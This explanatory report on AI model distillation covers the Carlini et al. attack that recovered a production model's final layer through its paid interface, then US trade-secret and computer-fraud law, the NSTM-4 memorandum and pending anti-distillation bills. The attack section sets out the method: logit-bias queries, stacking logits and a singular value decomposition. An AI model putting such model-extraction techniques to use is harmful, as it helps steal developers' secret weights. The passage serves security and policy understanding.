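Companies distil their own models into small ones to run them cheaply in many places. Each additional data centre is another place to steal from, and a model that runs on customers' own devices, as Muse Glimmer does, is in effect already outside the company's control. If a company distils a dangerous frontier ability into 27 billion weights, it also makes that ability much easier to steal. The student model may therefore need stricter protection than its size or price suggests.

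### When an interface leaks weights

Copying outputs normally gives a distiller none of the teacher's weights. Carlini and colleagues found an exception in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), where they recovered the last layer of several commercial models through the ordinary paid interface.

That layer turns a short list of d internal numbers, h, into a logit for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary:

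z = Wh

W is a table of V × d weights. Since d is much smaller than V, the logits can't vary freely. If d were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, every list of five logits would be a mixture of the same two lists. An attacker who had collected two different lists could build any later one from them. A real attacker sends more than d prompts, stacks the lists of logits into one large table and uses a singular value decomposition to count how many are independent. That number is d, which some companies keep secret. The decomposition also yields W, except for an unknown d × d table that mixes its columns.

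The interfaces showed only the probabilities of a few top tokens, but they let customers raise or lower a chosen token's logit. Carlini's team reconstructed the full list of logits by raising one token after another into the top few. Recovering the layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, cost less than $20. The team estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's would have cost under $2,000.

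OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The leak was also small. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro's width (d = 7,168) and a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, this layer would hold about 930 million weights, or 0.06% of that model's 1.6 trillion. The earlier layers are not linear in this way, so the method can't simply be extended to them.

The attack falls on the boundary between copying outputs and stealing weights, in law as well as in engineering, because it obtained real, secret weights using only queries that any customer could send.

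### What the law forbids

American law is much clearer about stealing weights than about copying outputs. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unreleased weights fit that definition well. Under the Economic Espionage Act, stealing a trade secret carries up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offences for stealing files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers.

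A model's answers are harder to call secret when its owner sells them to anyone who pays. Whether systematically extracted outputs can be trade secrets is a novel question, according to Just Security. The Defend Trade Secrets Act permits reverse engineering, so a customer may take a lawfully obtained product apart to learn how it works. But the Act also lists misrepresentation among the improper ways to acquire a secret, and opening thousands of accounts under false names looks a lot like misrepresentation.

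The closest precedent may be *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes that a website gave out one at a time. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that taking enough quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A model's owner could similarly argue that collecting millions of answers amounts to taking the model. The analogy is imperfect because the quotes were the contents of the database, whereas a teacher model's answers are not its weights, and the student model ends up with different weights.

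The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation. Just Security suggests it may fit better than trade-secret law, because the distillers deliberately used fraudulent credentials to get past access restrictions. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, ruling in *Van Buren v. United States* that a person doesn't break it merely by misusing access they legitimately have. A customer who signs up honestly and then trains a competing model on the answers has therefore probably committed only a breach of contract, for which the owner can close the account and sue for damages. Paying for access with a stolen credit card is still a crime.

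The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, concludes that neither Act is likely to be enough against industrial-scale extraction by state-affiliated groups. Enforcement is the more basic obstacle. Just Security points out that the United States would struggle to enforce a criminal indictment against anyone in China under any law. The same is true for a Chinese hacker who steals weights. The difference between the two bodies of law matters most for people and companies within reach of US law enforcement, such as employees, resellers and cloud providers.

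### NSTM-4 and the bills in Congress

In NSTM-4, the memorandum that Kratsios signed in April 2026, the White House committed to telling American companies about distillation campaigns, helping them coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring "a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum creates no new offence and imposes no penalty.

The State Department followed the memo with warnings to other governments and a formal protest to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander". Uren compares the measures to two decades of ineffective American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft. Uren considers chip controls the strongest tool available, regrets that the memo didn't mention them, and suggests they were left out because President Trump was about to meet President Xi. In July, before the security agencies'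 joint advisory, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026).

Congress has several bills that would go further. The main one in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, known as H.R. 8283, would protect the "key technical features" of closed American models. Just Security describes how it would work:

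- Within 180 days, the government would have to identify who has extracted capabilities from American models and who supplied the fraudulent accounts.
- It would publish the names in a list of attackers and update its assessment every year for three years.
- Officials would then vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it.
- The president could also freeze a company's American assets, but wouldn't have to.

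Just Security defends leaving sanctions optional because a president can bargain with a threat only if he is free not to carry it out. It also says the assessment itself would be valuable because it could establish how central distillation is to each developer's models. A government finding on that would be more useful than another count of exchanges, if the government explained its evidence.

A House committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 in April, but The Lobby (2026), a bill tracker, lists passage by the full House as pending. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Just Security noted in the spring that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. Among the bill's supporters, IAPS wants amendments on how distillation relates to trade-secret theft, and the Center for Data Innovation wants to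 make sure the bill doesn't discourage legitimate research. Industry groups worry about the burden on cloud companies that would have to screen their customers.

The Senate counterpart is the BLADE Act, short for the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it on 5 August, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. One of its sponsors, Tim Scott, chairs that committee, according to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty (2026).

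Two narrower bills focus on defence rather than punishment. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which members of both chambers introduced in July, would let AI companies share more information about attacks, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026). Companies hesitate to do this because sharing information with competitors could break antitrust law. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Johnson reported on in October, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on defending against distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on, which may be the hardest part.

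The US government doesn't need a new law to put a company on the Entity List, and it had already listed Z.ai in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government hadn't listed any company over distillation by mid-October 2026. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended penalising illicit extraction. Listing would make it harder for a company to get American chips and software, but any student model whose weights are already public would remain available.

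### The labs' own training data

American AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Johnson notes that media organisations, artists and others are suing them over it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Critics ask why a company that trained its model on millions of books without permission should be able to forbid others from training their own models on its outputs.

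The objection is strong against the claim that learning from another's work is itself theft. In the lawsuit that Anthropic settled, the judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but keeping pirated copies was not. If that distinction is sound, it also applies to distillers, whose learning from a model's answers may be fair even if the way they obtained those answers was not. The companies also cannot rely much on copyright in the answers, because American courts require a human author.

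The companies can reply that their customers accepted a contract, whereas most authors never made one with them. This is only partly convincing, because many websites also had terms that forbade scraping, and AI companies didn't always respect them. The companies' complaint about fraud holds up better against this criticism, as it does against China's charge of a double standard.

The government's security argument doesn't depend on the companies' conduct either, because a distilled model that helps a foreign military does so whether or not the teacher's training data was lawful. But that argument justifies restrictions only in proportion to how much ability distillation transfers. The objection also fails for weight theft. A publisher with a good claim against Anthropic could seek damages in court, but nobody suggests that it could steal the weights.
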